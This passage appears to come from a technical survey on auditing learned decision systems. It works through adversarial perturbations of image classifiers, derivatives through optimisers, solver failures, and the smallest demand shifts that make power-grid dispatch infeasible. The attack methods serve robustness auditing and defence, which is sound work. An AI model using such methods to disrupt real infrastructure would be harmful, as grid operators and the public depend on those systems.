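| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 73.3% | 49.1% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 77.4% | 52.0% |

Their method was also 5 to 42 times faster. The comparison somewhat favors it, because they stopped the older method after ten iterations to save time. On CIFAR-100, a random pattern of this size already fooled the model on half of the images, so the budget was too large to show much about particular directions. Their method also chose each step by counting fooled images, so the results show how well an eigenvector can guide a search, but not how well the first eigenvector would have done by itself.

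Such maps summarise some systems better than others, according to the same study. In each of four inner layers of VGG-19, which had 8,192 to 16,384 neurons, between 36 and 105 directions accounted for nearly all of the loss's sensitivity. The eigenvalues of ResNet-110 fell off much more slowly. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because each layer of a ResNet adds its result to its own input, which keeps the loss sensitive to many directions. An auditor should therefore look at all the eigenvalues before summarising a system by its first few directions.

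Spreading a small change over every input suits photographs better than power systems, where an attacker may reach only a few sensors. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, adapted the 2017 method to this constraint. After each round of power iteration, they kept only the largest entries of the vector and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number kept until 5% of pixels remained. Using 256 images, they reached fooling rates of 15% for EfficientNetB3, 52.5% for a vision transformer and 95% for ResNet152.

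Kuvshinova and colleagues' sparse patterns did better than the dense ones of 2017 on all nine networks, but the comparison is uneven because the sparse patterns could change a pixel by its full range and the dense ones by only about 4%. For the output norm, q = 1 worked best, whereas the 2017 study had found that higher values worked better, up to about 5. Kuvshinova and colleagues chose the norm, the layer and the patch size through a search that took 765 hours of GPU time. The search was feasible because they could count changed labels, and an auditor would need an equally clear measure of harm to make the same choices for a policy.

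A system's vulnerability to sparse changes depends on how its sensitivity is spread over the inputs. The length of each column of J measures one input's effect on all the outputs, and *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) uses the spread of these lengths to define an effective perturbation dimension for models of nuclear reactor cooling. Two systems can have the same largest singular value even if one depends on a single sensor and the other on a thousand sensors that would all have to be altered together.

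## Taking derivatives through an optimiser that turns predictions into decisions

To differentiate a whole system, an auditor needs the derivative of the decision rule as well as the model's Jacobian. When the rule is an optimiser, a program usually has to search for the best plan because no formula gives the decision directly from the prediction. An auditor could apply automatic differentiation to every step of that search, but implicit differentiation usually takes less computation. It finds the derivative of the best plan by differentiating a known set of equations that the plan satisfies.

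### From optimality conditions to a derivative

Suppose two plants must together meet a demand of d = 90 MW. Running plant A at a MW costs 0.1a² dollars an hour, and running plant B at b MW costs 0.2b². One more MW therefore costs 0.2a at plant A and 0.4b at plant B. In the cheapest plan these two figures are equal, because otherwise the operator could save money by moving output from one plant to the other. If p is their common value, the plan satisfies

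0.2a = p,  0.4b = p,  a + b = d.

The solution is a = 60, b = 30 and p = $12. Differentiating all three equations with respect to d gives 0.2a′ = p′, 0.4b′ = p′ and a′ + b′ = 1, so a′ = 2/3 and b′ = 1/3. Each extra MW of demand raises plant A's output by two thirds of a MW and plant B's by one third. If the demand forecast rises by 3 MW per degree, then by the chain rule plant A's output rises by 2 MW per degree and plant B's by 1 MW per degree.

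These equations are a simple case of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The general conditions attach a number, called a multiplier or dual variable, to each constraint:

- The gradient of the cost, plus the constraints' gradients weighted by their multipliers, is zero.
- The plan satisfies every constraint.
- No inequality constraint has a negative multiplier.
- An inequality constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero.

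Let w be the plan together with its multipliers, let y be the prediction, and write the equations among these conditions as F(w, y) = 0. By the implicit function theorem, if the matrix ∂F/∂w is invertible, then w is a smooth function of y near the solution, and

dw/dy = −(∂F/∂w)⁻¹ ∂F/∂y.

The auditor multiplies the rows of dw/dy that correspond to the plan by the model's Jacobian. For a single outcome, reverse mode requires solving only one linear system, however many inputs there are.

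That system can be large, but most of it is often irrelevant. In *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems*, Xu and Teng (2026) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, constraints that the solution satisfies with room to spare can be dropped without changing the derivative. Dropping them and using faster methods to solve the original problem cut one round of training on a 118-node test grid with a 24-hour schedule from 38.65 to 9.55 minutes. Taking derivatives through an optimiser is therefore practical at a fairly realistic scale.

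### Conditions for the derivative to exist

The regularity conditions are independent active constraints, strict complementarity and second-order sufficiency. A constraint is active if the plan sits exactly at its limit.

Active constraints are independent if none of them repeats what the others require. If an operator entered the same binding plant limit twice, the multiplier could be split between the two copies in any way. The matrix ∂F/∂w would then not be invertible, although the plan would still respond normally.

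Strict complementarity means that every active inequality has a positive multiplier, so relaxing it would lower the cost. Suppose plant A can produce at most 70 MW, which it reaches when demand is 105 MW. Just below that demand, plant A supplies two thirds of an extra MW and plant B supplies one third. Just above it, plant B supplies the whole extra MW. Strict complementarity fails at exactly 105 MW, where the limit is active but its multiplier is zero, and the plan has a different derivative on each side.

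Second-order sufficiency means that the cost function curves upward in every direction the active constraints allow. If both plants produced at a flat $12 per MWh, any split of output between them would be optimal, so the derivative of the plan would be undefined.

Solvers also stop slightly short of the exact solution, so software must use a tolerance to decide which constraints count as active. Xu and Teng warn that too tight a tolerance can leave out a binding constraint, while too loose a one can include redundant constraints and make the system singular. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with a few tolerances and on both sides of any nearby limit.

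### Why regret is second order in a smooth problem

Suppose a system starts from a perfect prediction and takes the best decision z*. A small input change u then shifts the decision by Ju, where J is now the Jacobian of the decision with respect to the inputs. If g is the gradient of the true cost at z* and H is its matrix of second derivatives (its curvature), then

regret ≈ gᵀJu + ½ uᵀJᵀHJu.

Without constraints, g is zero at the best decision, so the first term vanishes. It also vanishes if the prediction error leaves the active constraints where they are. In that case g is a weighted sum of those constraints' gradients, and Ju moves along the constraints instead of across them. What remains is

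regret ≈ ½ uᵀJᵀHJu.

Halving the input change cuts the regret to a quarter. If the constraints are curved, H must include their curvature, weighted by the Lagrange multipliers.

The input direction that moves the decision most need not be the one that causes the most regret. For example, if J = diag(3, 1) and H = diag(1, 100), a unit change in input 1 moves the decision by 3 and causes a regret of ½ × 9 = 4.5. A unit change in input 2 moves the decision by only 1 but causes a regret of ½ × 100 = 50. To find the direction that causes the most regret, the auditor takes the top eigenvector of JᵀHJ instead of JᵀJ.

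The curvature alone doesn't give the ranking either, because J depends on H. Suppose the model predicts the prices y, and the optimiser minimises the objective ½zᵀHz − yᵀz. The best decision is H⁻¹y, so higher curvature makes the decision change less when the prices change. With H = diag(1, 100), a unit error in the first price causes a regret of 0.5, and a unit error in the second causes only 0.005. In the example above, input 2 can cause more regret than input 1 only because the model's prediction changes by 100 per unit of input 2, compared with 3 per unit of input 1.

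Regret is no longer second order when a wrong prediction shifts a constraint and nobody can cheaply correct the plan. For example, suppose actual demand in the two-plant system is 90 MW but the forecast is too low.

| Forecast error | Regret if plant B makes up the shortfall | Regret if emergency power costs $100 per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 3 MW | $1.20 | $264.60 |
| 6 MW | $4.80 | $530.40 |

Doubling the error quadruples the regret in the middle column, where regret is small, and roughly doubles it in the last column, where regret is large. As in the two-region system, the effect of the error depends on what the operator can still correct.

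The formula also assumes a perfect starting prediction. If the decision is already off by e, the regret is ½(e + Ju)ᵀH(e + Ju), which has a first-order term in u. In the diagonal example, moving input 2 by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the regret if the starting prediction is perfect, but 1.5 if the decision is already off by 0.1 in the same direction.

### Jumps in linear and integer programs

Many real schedulers solve linear programs, in which the cost and constraints are all straight-line functions, or integer programs, in which some decisions must be whole numbers, such as whether a plant is on or off. If the model predicts the costs in such a program, the best decision typically stays the same over a range of predictions and then jumps to another. Its derivative is zero within each range and undefined at the jumps. (If the model predicts a limit or a demand in a linear program, the decision can move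 smoothly until a different set of constraints becomes active, as in the two-region power system.)

In such cases the auditor should measure the smallest input change that alters the decision. Suppose a buyer chooses the cheapest of three suppliers, and the model predicts prices of $50 for A, $53 for B and $70 for C. The derivative of the choice with respect to each input is zero. For B to look cheaper than A, the inputs must change enough to close the $3 gap between them. If the model has two inputs that close the gap at rates of $2 and $1 per unit, the smallest change that closes it has a Euclidean length of 3/√(2² + 1²) = 1.34.

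A more distant jump can matter more than the nearest one. If the same inputs close the $20 gap between A and C at rates of $12 and $9 per unit, a change of length 20/√(12² + 9²) = 1.33 is enough to switch the choice to C. The two mistakes are about equally easy to cause, but one costs $3 and the other $20, so an audit should report both the distance to each jump and the regret beyond it. These distances are exact only if the model is linear over that range.

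A large integer program has too many alternatives to list, but Xu and colleagues showed that a solver can sometimes search them all without listing them. A neural network made of ReLU units and the KKT conditions of a suitable scheduling problem can both be written as linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. Maximising the final cost subject to these constraints gives the worst input change within the perturbation budget. In their power system, this exact search found input changes that raised the cost more than those found by 30 steps of gradient search. It took so much computation that they ran it on only 15 samples, and it did not apply to changes in the electrical properties of the lines.

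### What smoothed surrogates hide

Training by gradient descent needs derivatives that aren't zero, so researchers often replace an optimiser whose decisions jump as predictions change with a smooth approximation, called a surrogate. In *CVaR-Guided Decision-Focused Learning and Risk-Triggered Re-Optimization*, Cao and Xu (2026) let yes-or-no variables take values between 0 and 1 and add a small multiple of the decision vector's squared length to the cost. The surrogate then has a unique solution, which they differentiate using its KKT conditions. The deployed system still solves the original problem.

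The choice between suppliers A and B shows what a surrogate can hide. Let s be the share bought from A, and add (ρ/2)(s² + (1 − s)²) to the cost, where ρ sets the amount of smoothing. The best share is then

s = ½ + (price of B − price of A)/(2ρ),

cut off at 0 and 1. With ρ = 10 and a price gap of $3, the surrogate buys 65% from A, and the share falls by 5 percentage points for each dollar by which the gap narrows. The real system buys everything from A until the gap closes, and then everything from B. With ρ = 1, the surrogate also buys everything from A, but its derivative is zero again.

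More smoothing thus makes the gradient more usable but the modelled decision less realistic. A zero gradient from a surrogate does not show that the real system is robust, and the real decision can jump sharply where the surrogate's changes only gradually. An auditor can still use the surrogate to choose which input changes to try, but should then run each one through the deployed system's optimiser.

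### Optimisers that amplify errors

An optimiser can be highly sensitive even without a learned model feeding it. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (Sofer, Shaked and colleagues, 2025) begins with least squares, which finds the s that brings As closest to a measurement x. The solution is (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀx, so the most sensitive direction is the right singular vector of (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ with the largest singular value. The optimiser amplifies an error in that direction by this singular value, which equals 1/σmin, where σmin is the smallest singular value of A. The amplification therefore grows as σmin approaches zero.

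Sofer and colleagues then tested optimisers for three harder tasks, and small deliberate changes disturbed the results in all three. In one, an optimiser sets up a transmitter's antennas from measurements of the radio channels. Altering those measurements reduced the data rate as much as raising the background noise by more than 50% would have.

A small example shows how large the amplification can be. The equations z₁ + z₂ = 2 and z₁ + 1.02z₂ = 2.02 have the solution (1, 1). Changing 2.02 to 2.01 moves the solution to (1.5, 0.5). The coefficient matrix has singular values of about 2.01 and 0.01, so an error in the worst direction on the right-hand side becomes about 100 times larger in the solution.

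### Inputs that leave the solver without a valid answer

If a model predicts the coefficients of the constraints, an input change can reduce σmin to zero. The matrix is then singular, and the solver may have no valid answer. *Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, 2022) studied this failure. NaN stands for "not a number", the value that computers return for undefined arithmetic.

They use the classical result that the distance from a matrix A to the nearest singular matrix is exactly σmin, the smallest singular value of A, when the size of a matrix change is measured by its largest singular value. This gives an auditor a minimum distance to failure, because if a unit change in the input can change A by at most L, no input change smaller than σmin/L can make A singular. The condition number, σmax/σmin, measures how close A is to singular relative to its size, and is infinite when A is singular.

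Wong and colleagues tested three systems in which a neural network sets the constraints of an optimiser:

- a synthetic problem of assigning items to bins, with constraint matrices of 40 × 50 and 50 × 50
- Jigsaw Sudoku, a puzzle with irregular regions, where the network reads the digits and regions from an image
- speed planning for a self-driving car, where the network reads a traffic sign and the optimiser chooses a speed and acceleration

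They searched for harmful inputs in three ways: by aiming for a matrix with a row or column of zeros, by aiming for the nearest singular matrix, and by following the gradient of the condition number. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced NaN.

| System | Row or column of zeros | Nearest singular matrix | Gradient of condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 40 × 50 | 100 | 0.67 | 85.33 |
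| Synthetic, 50 × 50 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 100 | 6.67 | 53.33 |
| Speed planning | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Aiming for the nearest singular matrix worked worst, although in theory it should have been easiest. Rounding errors made the target matrix slightly non-singular, so the solver still returned an answer. The gradient search often stalled at a condition number that was high but not high enough to make the solver fail. An auditor who ran only these two searches on the speed planner would have wrongly concluded that it was safe. The smallest singular value is a good warning sign, but whether a solver fails also depends on its arithmetic.

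The success rates give little information about small input changes, because the searches could use any valid input. In the speed planner, the searches could alter only the picture of the sign, not the car's own measurements. After some manual tuning, Wong and colleagues also found failures in which no pixel changed by more than 0.2 (Sudoku) or 0.32 (traffic signs) on a scale of 0 to 1. Those changes are visible, but the pictures remain recognisable.

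Ordinary robustness checks can miss this danger. In the Sudoku system, maximising the output never produced NaN, because the condition number levelled off at about 1,000. Limiting the largest singular value of A didn't help, because failure depends on the smallest one.

### Bounding the condition number

Wong and colleagues' repair adds a step between the network and the solver. It computes the singular values of A and, if the condition number exceeds a chosen bound B, raises every singular value below σmax/B to that level. The algorithm listing has "min" at this step, but the text makes clear that small values should be raised. The repair changes A by at most σmax/B, and no search produced NaN with B set to 2, 10, 100 or 200.

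The repaired solver solves a slightly different problem. In the two-equation example, B = 100 raises the smaller singular value from 0.01 to 0.02. The solution becomes about (1.24, 0.75) instead of (1.5, 0.5), and it misses each original equation by less than 0.003. Wong and colleagues proved that the distance between the repaired solution and a true one, divided by the repaired solution's length, is at most the original condition number divided by B. That bound is weak for a nearly singular matrix, but the system can report it as a warning.

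They also trained new models with the repair in place and measured performance on new, unaltered data. Lower losses are better.

| Bound B | Synthetic 40 × 50, loss | Synthetic 50 × 50, loss | Sudoku, accuracy | Speed planning, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 24.99 | 4.43 | 91% | 7,929 |
| 2 | 9.14 | 6.41 | 94% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 11.67 | 11.53 | 96% | 83.3 |
| 100 | 23.36 | 6.36 | 93% | 117.8 |
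| 200 | 23.27 | 3.93 | 93% | 1,381.9 |

In every column, at least one bound improved on the original, perhaps because the repair also steadies the gradients in training. But three of the four bounds made the 50 × 50 model worse, so the bound needs tuning. The unrepaired speed planner's huge loss had a standard deviation of 38,565 across training runs, which suggests that a few very bad runs account for most of the average.

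The rest of the system can at least detect a NaN. In one version of the speed planner, the solver's output violated the planner's constraints 38.6% of the time, for example by giving a negative speed. The solver did not report an error when the constraints contradicted each other, whereas another solver reported that the same kind of problem had no solution. These findings are for software from around 2021, but any auditor can run the same check by substituting the returned decision into the constraints.

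Wong and colleagues object to using a fallback action instead of the repair, though it might seem simpler, because no single action is safe in every situation. The safest speed on a highway, for example, depends on the traffic. This objection is strong for a car, but a slower system, such as a day-ahead power scheduler, may have time to call a human operator.

### How robust are decision-focused models?

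Decision-focused learning trains a model on the quality of the decisions it leads to instead of the accuracy of its predictions. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, compared ten such methods with a model trained only for accuracy. The three tasks were finding the shortest path across a video-game map, choosing a portfolio of assets, and choosing the most valuable set of items within a capacity limit (a knapsack problem). Farhat used the fast gradient sign method to run two attacks, a prediction attack that raises the prediction error and a decision attack that raises the regret.

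In the knapsack problem, the models' order of robustness to one attack was reversed for the other. Models with the lowest initial regret resisted the prediction attack best and the decision attack worst. Many of them had learned predictions that were far from the true values but led to good choices. All the methods were fairly robust on the portfolio and map tasks, where predictions were mostly close to the true values. Farhat concludes that a model is more vulnerable if it reaches good decisions through inaccurate predictions.

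This is plausible, because training a model only on decisions doesn't directly reward it for keeping its predictions far from the point where the decision changes. The evidence is limited, though. The decision attack used each method's own surrogate gradient, so a method could look robust merely because its surrogate was a poor guide for the attack. Models with high regret at the start also had less room to get worse. Farhat didn't run the decision attack on the accuracy-trained model, and some methods could not run on every task. Two methods that estimate gradients by solving the problem again with altered costs were among the most robust in five of the six problem settings, but the benchmark can't show whether they are actually robust or just give the attack poor gradients. Testing every model on every altered input would help to distinguish the two.

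### Training for robustness

Robust training exposes a model to harmful changes while it learns. In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*, Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues studied when this can help if the true values drift after training. They proved that if a model can fit the data perfectly, anticipating the worst drift improves its decisions only when the penalty for mistakes is asymmetric.

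For example, suppose a hospital loses $1 for each unused bed and $9 for each missing one, and demand may be up to 10 beds above or below what it expects. If it plans for the expected demand, it could lose $90. Planning for 8 extra beds cuts the worst loss to $18, which occurs if demand is 10 beds above or 10 beds below expectations. If unused and missing beds cost the same, planning for the expected demand already gives the smallest worst-case loss.

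In the experiments, ordinary decision-focused training did better than accuracy-based training on the two asymmetric tasks, even when the accuracy-based training anticipated drift. Robust decision-focused training did better still on a hospital-bed task when the drift was large. It also helped on a symmetric portfolio task, where the theorem predicts no benefit. This is probably because real models don't fit their data perfectly.

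The clearest results on input changes come from the power system of Xu and colleagues. They trained load forecasters against different kinds of worst-case change and measured the final cost of the schedules. All the robustly trained systems in the table faced the largest changes used in training, which were 0.03 for the rescaled weather inputs and 15% for the lines' electrical properties.

| Training | No change | Inputs changed | Lines changed | Both changed |
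|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on cost | 201.6 | 1,792.1 | 3,468.4 | 5,214.4 |
| Robust, on forecast error | 437.0 | 1,125.5 | 3,881.6 | 4,624.0 |
| Robust, on cost, inputs changed | 239.4 | 1,022.1 | 3,220.6 | 4,507.0 |
| Robust, on cost, lines changed | 214.0 | 1,434.5 | 453.2 | 1,502.0 |
| Robust, on cost, both changed | 274.7 | 1,226.3 | 495.7 | 1,274.0 |

Robust training on forecast error more than doubled the ordinary cost and gave no protection against changes to the lines. Training against changed lines protected the system far better and raised the ordinary cost by only about 6%. So a forecaster can learn to compensate for errors elsewhere in the system, but only if its training includes them. Training on changed inputs also lowered the cost of the worst changes that the exact search found, so it helped against more than the gradient attack used in training.

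Training can also change an optimiser's own settings, such as its step sizes. Sofer and colleagues limited one optimiser to five steps and tuned it on data, which made it more sensitive than the original. Ordinary tuning made another optimiser less sensitive. Tuning against worst-case changes made both more robust but slightly reduced their accuracy on unaltered data. An auditor should therefore repeat the sensitivity analysis after any retuning, even if the forecaster hasn't changed.

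Cao and Xu train for rare, difficult conditions rather than attacks by giving extra weight to the worst 5% of forecasting losses. On a day of extreme demand in a simulated 33-node microgrid, the operating cost was $4,175, compared with $4,297 under ordinary decision-focused training. They did not test deliberately altered inputs, so this is evidence that their method makes the system less fragile, but not that it makes the system harder to manipulate.

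## Dual variables: which constraints make the system costly or impossible to run

An auditor who only needs to know how an input affects the planned cost can skip most of the work of implicit differentiation. A solver that finds the cheapest plan usually also returns a dual variable for each constraint, the rate at which the lowest possible cost changes as that constraint's limit shifts. If no plan can satisfy all the constraints, many solvers return a related set of numbers that proves it. The auditor can use those numbers to work out how far the inputs must move to make planning impossible.

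### Why a dual variable is a derivative

Suppose an optimiser chooses a plan z to minimise a cost C(z), subject to constraints gᵢ(z) ≤ bᵢ. Let V(b) be the lowest cost it can reach with limits b. The dual variables λᵢ ≥ 0 replace these limits with charges. The planner may exceed limit i but pays λᵢ for each unit of excess, and earns λᵢ for each unit left unused. The total bill is the Lagrangian,

L(z) = C(z) + Σ λᵢ(gᵢ(z) − bᵢ).

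If the problem is convex and meets some mild conditions, there are charges, called the optimal dual variables, at which the planner gains nothing from being allowed to break the limits. The lowest value of L then equals V(b).

Now change the limits to b′ and take any plan z that satisfies them. Since gᵢ(z) ≤ b′ᵢ,

V(b) ≤ L(z) ≤ C(z) + Σ λᵢ(b′ᵢ − bᵢ).

This is true of every such plan, including the cheapest, which costs V(b′). Therefore

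V(b′) ≥ V(b) − Σ λᵢ(b′ᵢ − bᵢ).

The right-hand side is a line (or a plane, with several limits) that touches V at b and never rises above V. If V has a derivative at b, that derivative must equal the slope of the line, so ∂V/∂bᵢ = −λᵢ.

The inequality is more informative than the derivative because it holds for changes of any size. Tightening a limit by 10 units raises the planned cost by at least 10λᵢ, and relaxing it by 10 units lowers it by at most 10λᵢ. An auditor who extrapolates from dual variables will therefore never overstate the planned cost of a tighter limit, but may badly understate it.

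Some models predict prices instead of limits. The derivative of the planned cost with respect to a price is the quantity bought at that price, because small adjustments to an optimal plan have no first-order effect on its cost. In the two-region power system, a $1 rise in the cheap plant's price would add $90 an hour to the planned cost, since the plant produces 90 MW.

### The prices in the two-region system

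Let g₁ and g₂ be the two plants' outputs and f the flow on the line. The scheduler minimises 20g₁ + 100g₂ subject to

g₁ − f = d₁,  g₂ + f = d₂,  0 ≤ f ≤ 50,  0 ≤ g₁ ≤ 150,  0 ≤ g₂ ≤ 20.

Let π₁ and π₂ be the dual variables of the two demand equations, and σ that of the line's 50 MW limit. With no temperature errors, both plants run strictly between their limits, so the dual variables of those limits are zero. Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian with respect to g₁, g₂ and f to zero then gives

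π₁ = 20,  π₂ = 100,  σ = π₂ − π₁ = 80.

The two demand prices match the rates given earlier. An extra MW of line capacity saves $80, because it replaces a MW that costs $100 with one that costs $20. Total demand at these prices, minus the line capacity at $80 per MW, equals the planned cost: 40 × $20 + 55 × $100 − 50 × $80 = $2,300.

Multiplying the demand prices by the forecaster's Jacobian again gives the cost gradient, Jᵀπ = (60, 100). This takes one run of the solver and one reverse pass through the forecaster, however many inputs there are.

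The line's $80 doesn't appear in this gradient because no input affects the line's limit. Suppose instead that a second model predicted the line's capacity and lowered it by 1 MW for each degree of x2. A one-degree rise would then cost $180, with $100 for the extra demand and $80 for the lost capacity. A constraint with a high price therefore matters for an input audit only if some input can change its limit.

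### How far the prices hold

The prices stay the same until a different set of constraints becomes active. The table varies x2 and leaves x1 at zero.

| x2 (degrees) | Forecast for region 2 | Region 2 price | Line price | Planned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 45 MW | $20 | $0 | $1,700 |
| 0 | 55 MW | $100 | $80 | $2,300 |
| 14 | 69 MW | $100 | $80 | $3,700 |
| 17 | 72 MW | none | none | no feasible plan |

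Below x2 = −5, the line has spare capacity and the cheap plant supplies both regions, so the region 2 price drops to $20. An auditor who extrapolated from the $100 price would predict a planned cost of $1,300 at x2 = −10, which is $400 too low. At x2 = 15, the line and region 2's plant are both at their limits, and no plan is feasible for larger x2.

The prices are the same at 0 and 14 degrees, although the system is 15 degrees from failure at 0 and 1 degree from failure at 14. A dual variable measures the slope of the cost but doesn't measure the distance to the next change. Many linear-programming solvers can also report the range over which a price stays valid, which is 50 to 70 MW for region 2's demand. Solvers usually calculate these ranges by moving one limit at a time, so the ranges don't cover a change that alters many inputs together.

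The solution is degenerate at exactly x2 = −5, where the line is full and region 2's plant produces nothing. The next MW of demand would cost $100, but one MW less would save only $20. Every price between $20 and $100 satisfies the optimality conditions, so the solver may return any of them. An auditor who finds a degenerate solution should shift the limit slightly each way and report both prices.

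### Proving that no plan exists

At x2 = 17, the forecast for region 2 is 72 MW. The line can bring in at most 50 MW and the local plant can produce at most 20 MW, so region 2 can get at most 70 MW and no plan can meet the forecast. Anyone can check this without running the solver.

Farkas' lemma shows that every infeasible set of linear constraints has a proof of this kind. Write the constraints as Ap + b ≤ 0, where p is the part of the plan that the optimiser can adjust. Exactly one of these statements is true:

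- Some plan p satisfies Ap + b ≤ 0.
- Some weights μ ≥ 0 satisfy Aᵀμ = 0 and μᵀb > 0.

The weights μ are called a Farkas certificate. The two statements can't both be true, because multiplying the constraints by μ and adding them gives μᵀAp + μᵀb ≤ 0. The first term is zero for every plan, so μᵀb ≤ 0, which contradicts μᵀb > 0. The harder part of the lemma is proving that a certificate always exists when no plan does.

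Solvers often produce certificates as a by-product. *HALO-LP* (2026) describes a method for linear programs that solves a single system of equations to get either an optimal plan with its dual variables or a certificate that no optimal plan exists. *Goldfarb-Idnani Revisited* (2026) shows that when a well-known method for quadratic programs gets stuck because no plan exists, the multipliers it has already computed are a certificate. Certificates let an auditor tell a real contradiction from a numerical failure, which matters because Wong and colleagues found a solver that returned invalid plans without reporting an error.

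Certificates can also be short enough to read. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) explains that with d adjustable variables, some certificate always uses at most d + 1 inequalities. In the two-region system, the flow on the line is the only adjustable variable once the demand equations fix the plants' outputs, so two conflicting limits are enough to explain any failure.

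### The nearest failing shift for one certificate

To find out how close a working system is to failure, the auditor can add a shift δ in the predicted quantities to the constraints:

Ap + Bδ + c ≤ 0.

Fix any weights μ ≥ 0 with Aᵀμ = 0. By Farkas' lemma, these weights prove infeasibility as soon as μᵀ(Bδ + c) > 0, or

(Bᵀμ)ᵀδ > −μᵀc.

The right-hand side isn't negative, because a plan exists at δ = 0. For a given length of δ, the left-hand side is largest when δ points along Bᵀμ, where it equals the length of δ times the length of Bᵀμ. The nearest failing shift for this certificate therefore has direction Bᵀμ and length

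−μᵀc / |Bᵀμ|.

Strictly, a shift of this length only reaches the boundary, and any longer shift in the same direction leaves no plan.

An auditor who cares about the model's inputs can replace δ by Ju, where J is the model's Jacobian and u is the input change. The direction becomes JᵀBᵀμ, and the length becomes −μᵀc / |JᵀBᵀμ|. The two-region system has two certificates of interest:

| Conflicting limits | Spare capacity, −μᵀc | Demand direction, Bᵀμ | Shift in demand | Input direction, JᵀBᵀμ | Shift in inputs |
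|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line and region 2's plant | 15 MW | (0, 1) | 15 MW | (0, 1) | 15 degrees |
| Both plants | 75 MW | (1, 1) | 53 MW | (3, 1) | 23.7 degrees |

The conflict between the two plants arises when total demand exceeds their combined capacity of 170 MW. This conflict is much further away than the other one when measured in demand, but not by as much in temperature, because the forecast depends strongly on x1. If the forecaster added 6 MW per degree of x1 instead of 3, this conflict would be 12.3 degrees away and would become the nearest failure. The scheduler's weakest point is therefore not always the weakest point of the composed system.

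With a neural forecaster, these input distances are only approximate, so the auditor should run the full system along the pulled-back direction.

### Searching over all certificates

A single certificate gives only an upper bound on the distance to failure, because a nearer failure might have a different certificate. To find the nearest failure, the auditor has to choose μ and δ together. Checking any one δ is an easy linear program, but the joint search is nonconvex because the condition μᵀBδ + μᵀc > 0 contains products of the unknowns μ and δ.

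In the two-region system, the lines x2 = 15 and 3x1 + x2 = 75 bound the inputs that allow a feasible plan. The nearest point on the second line is (22.5, 7.5), 23.7 degrees from the starting point. Any small move along that line increases this distance, so a local search can stop there and miss the nearer failure at (0, 15).

*Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible* (Chevalier and Wheeler, 2025) studies this search for power grids. DC-OPF (DC optimal power flow) is a standard linear model for finding the cheapest generation that meets demand within the limits of plants and lines. The paper looks for the smallest change in demand, δ, that leaves no feasible plan, given the plants already switched on. On a test grid with 14 buses (connection points), a commercial solver found such a change with a squared length of 0.178, which turned out to be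 the smallest possible. But after an hour, the solver's lower bound was still 0, so it had not ruled out smaller changes of any size.

### A guarantee from a simple response rule

Chevalier and Wheeler got a useful lower bound by showing that a plan exists for every shift below a certain size. They suppose that generation follows a linear rule, p = p₀ + Gδ, which they call a control policy. The operator never has to use this rule, since it serves only to prove that some workable plan exists. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th rows of A and B, written as columns, constraint i becomes

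(aᵢᵀp₀ + cᵢ) + (Gᵀaᵢ + bᵢ)ᵀδ ≤ 0.

The first bracket is minus the slack (the room to spare) at δ = 0. The shortest shift that uses up the slack in constraint i has length slack / |Gᵀaᵢ + bᵢ|. The smallest of these lengths over all constraints is a guaranteed safe distance, because the rule gives a feasible plan for every shorter shift. Finding the best p₀ and G is also a nonconvex problem, but any choice that is feasible at δ = 0 gives a valid guarantee.

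In the two-region system, p is the flow on the line. If the flow can't respond to demand, the best choice is 45 MW. Region 2's plant then produces 10 MW and can raise or lower its output by 10 MW, so the guarantee is 10 MW. If the flow is instead 45 + δ₂/3, where δ₂ is the change in region 2's demand, the plant covers only two thirds of the change and reaches a limit when demand rises or falls by 15 MW. The line has 5 MW of spare capacity, so it also fills when demand rises by 15 MW. The guarantee is now 15 MW. This matches the size of the nearest failing shift from the certificates, which proves that no smaller failing shift exists.

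Chevalier and Wheeler proved that a linear rule can close the gap if some simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three) contains every shift smaller than the nearest failure and has a feasible plan at each corner. The rule blends the corner plans, and any blend satisfies the constraints because they are linear.

They ran both searches for 30 minutes on each of seven test grids. All sizes in the table are squared lengths.

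| Buses | Smallest failing shift found | Largest guarantee found | Lower bound without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.29 | 6.29 | 5.28 |
| 14 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0 |
| 24 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0 |
| 57 | 0.0547 | 0.0547 | 0 |
| 60 | 8.87 | 8.87 | 0 |
| 118 | 0.580 | 0.409 | 0 |

On each of the first six grids, the two results matched to within 1% and took less than half a second to compute. On the 118-bus grid, the smallest failing shift found was about 19% longer than the guaranteed safe distance. The solver proved that no linear rule can guarantee a safe distance greater than 0.409, so spending more time improving the rule wouldn't help. Either the search missed a smaller failing shift, or the grid can survive shifts that no single linear rule can handle.

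The failing shift on the 57-bus grid consisted of very small increases and decreases at many loads, so a monitor that looks for a large deviation at any one location could easily miss it. Chevalier and Wheeler say the method won't scale well to grids with many thousands of buses, because its matrices are dense and both searches are nonconvex. The method also treats demand at every location as free to change, but a real forecaster's inputs may produce only some of these patterns.

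### When the system has a fixed response

A grid may have a feasible plan that its controller would never choose. *Controller- and Communication-Aware Flexibility Margins for Electric Distribution Networks* (Kazi and Sundar, 2026) therefore uses a linear model of a local distribution network to measure how much demand can grow before a given controller breaks a limit. This margin is again the smallest ratio of slack to sensitivity, but the sensitivity now includes the controller's actual response. Because the paper considers only increases in demand, it leaves out the entries of each sensitivity vector where higher demand would move the system away from the limit.

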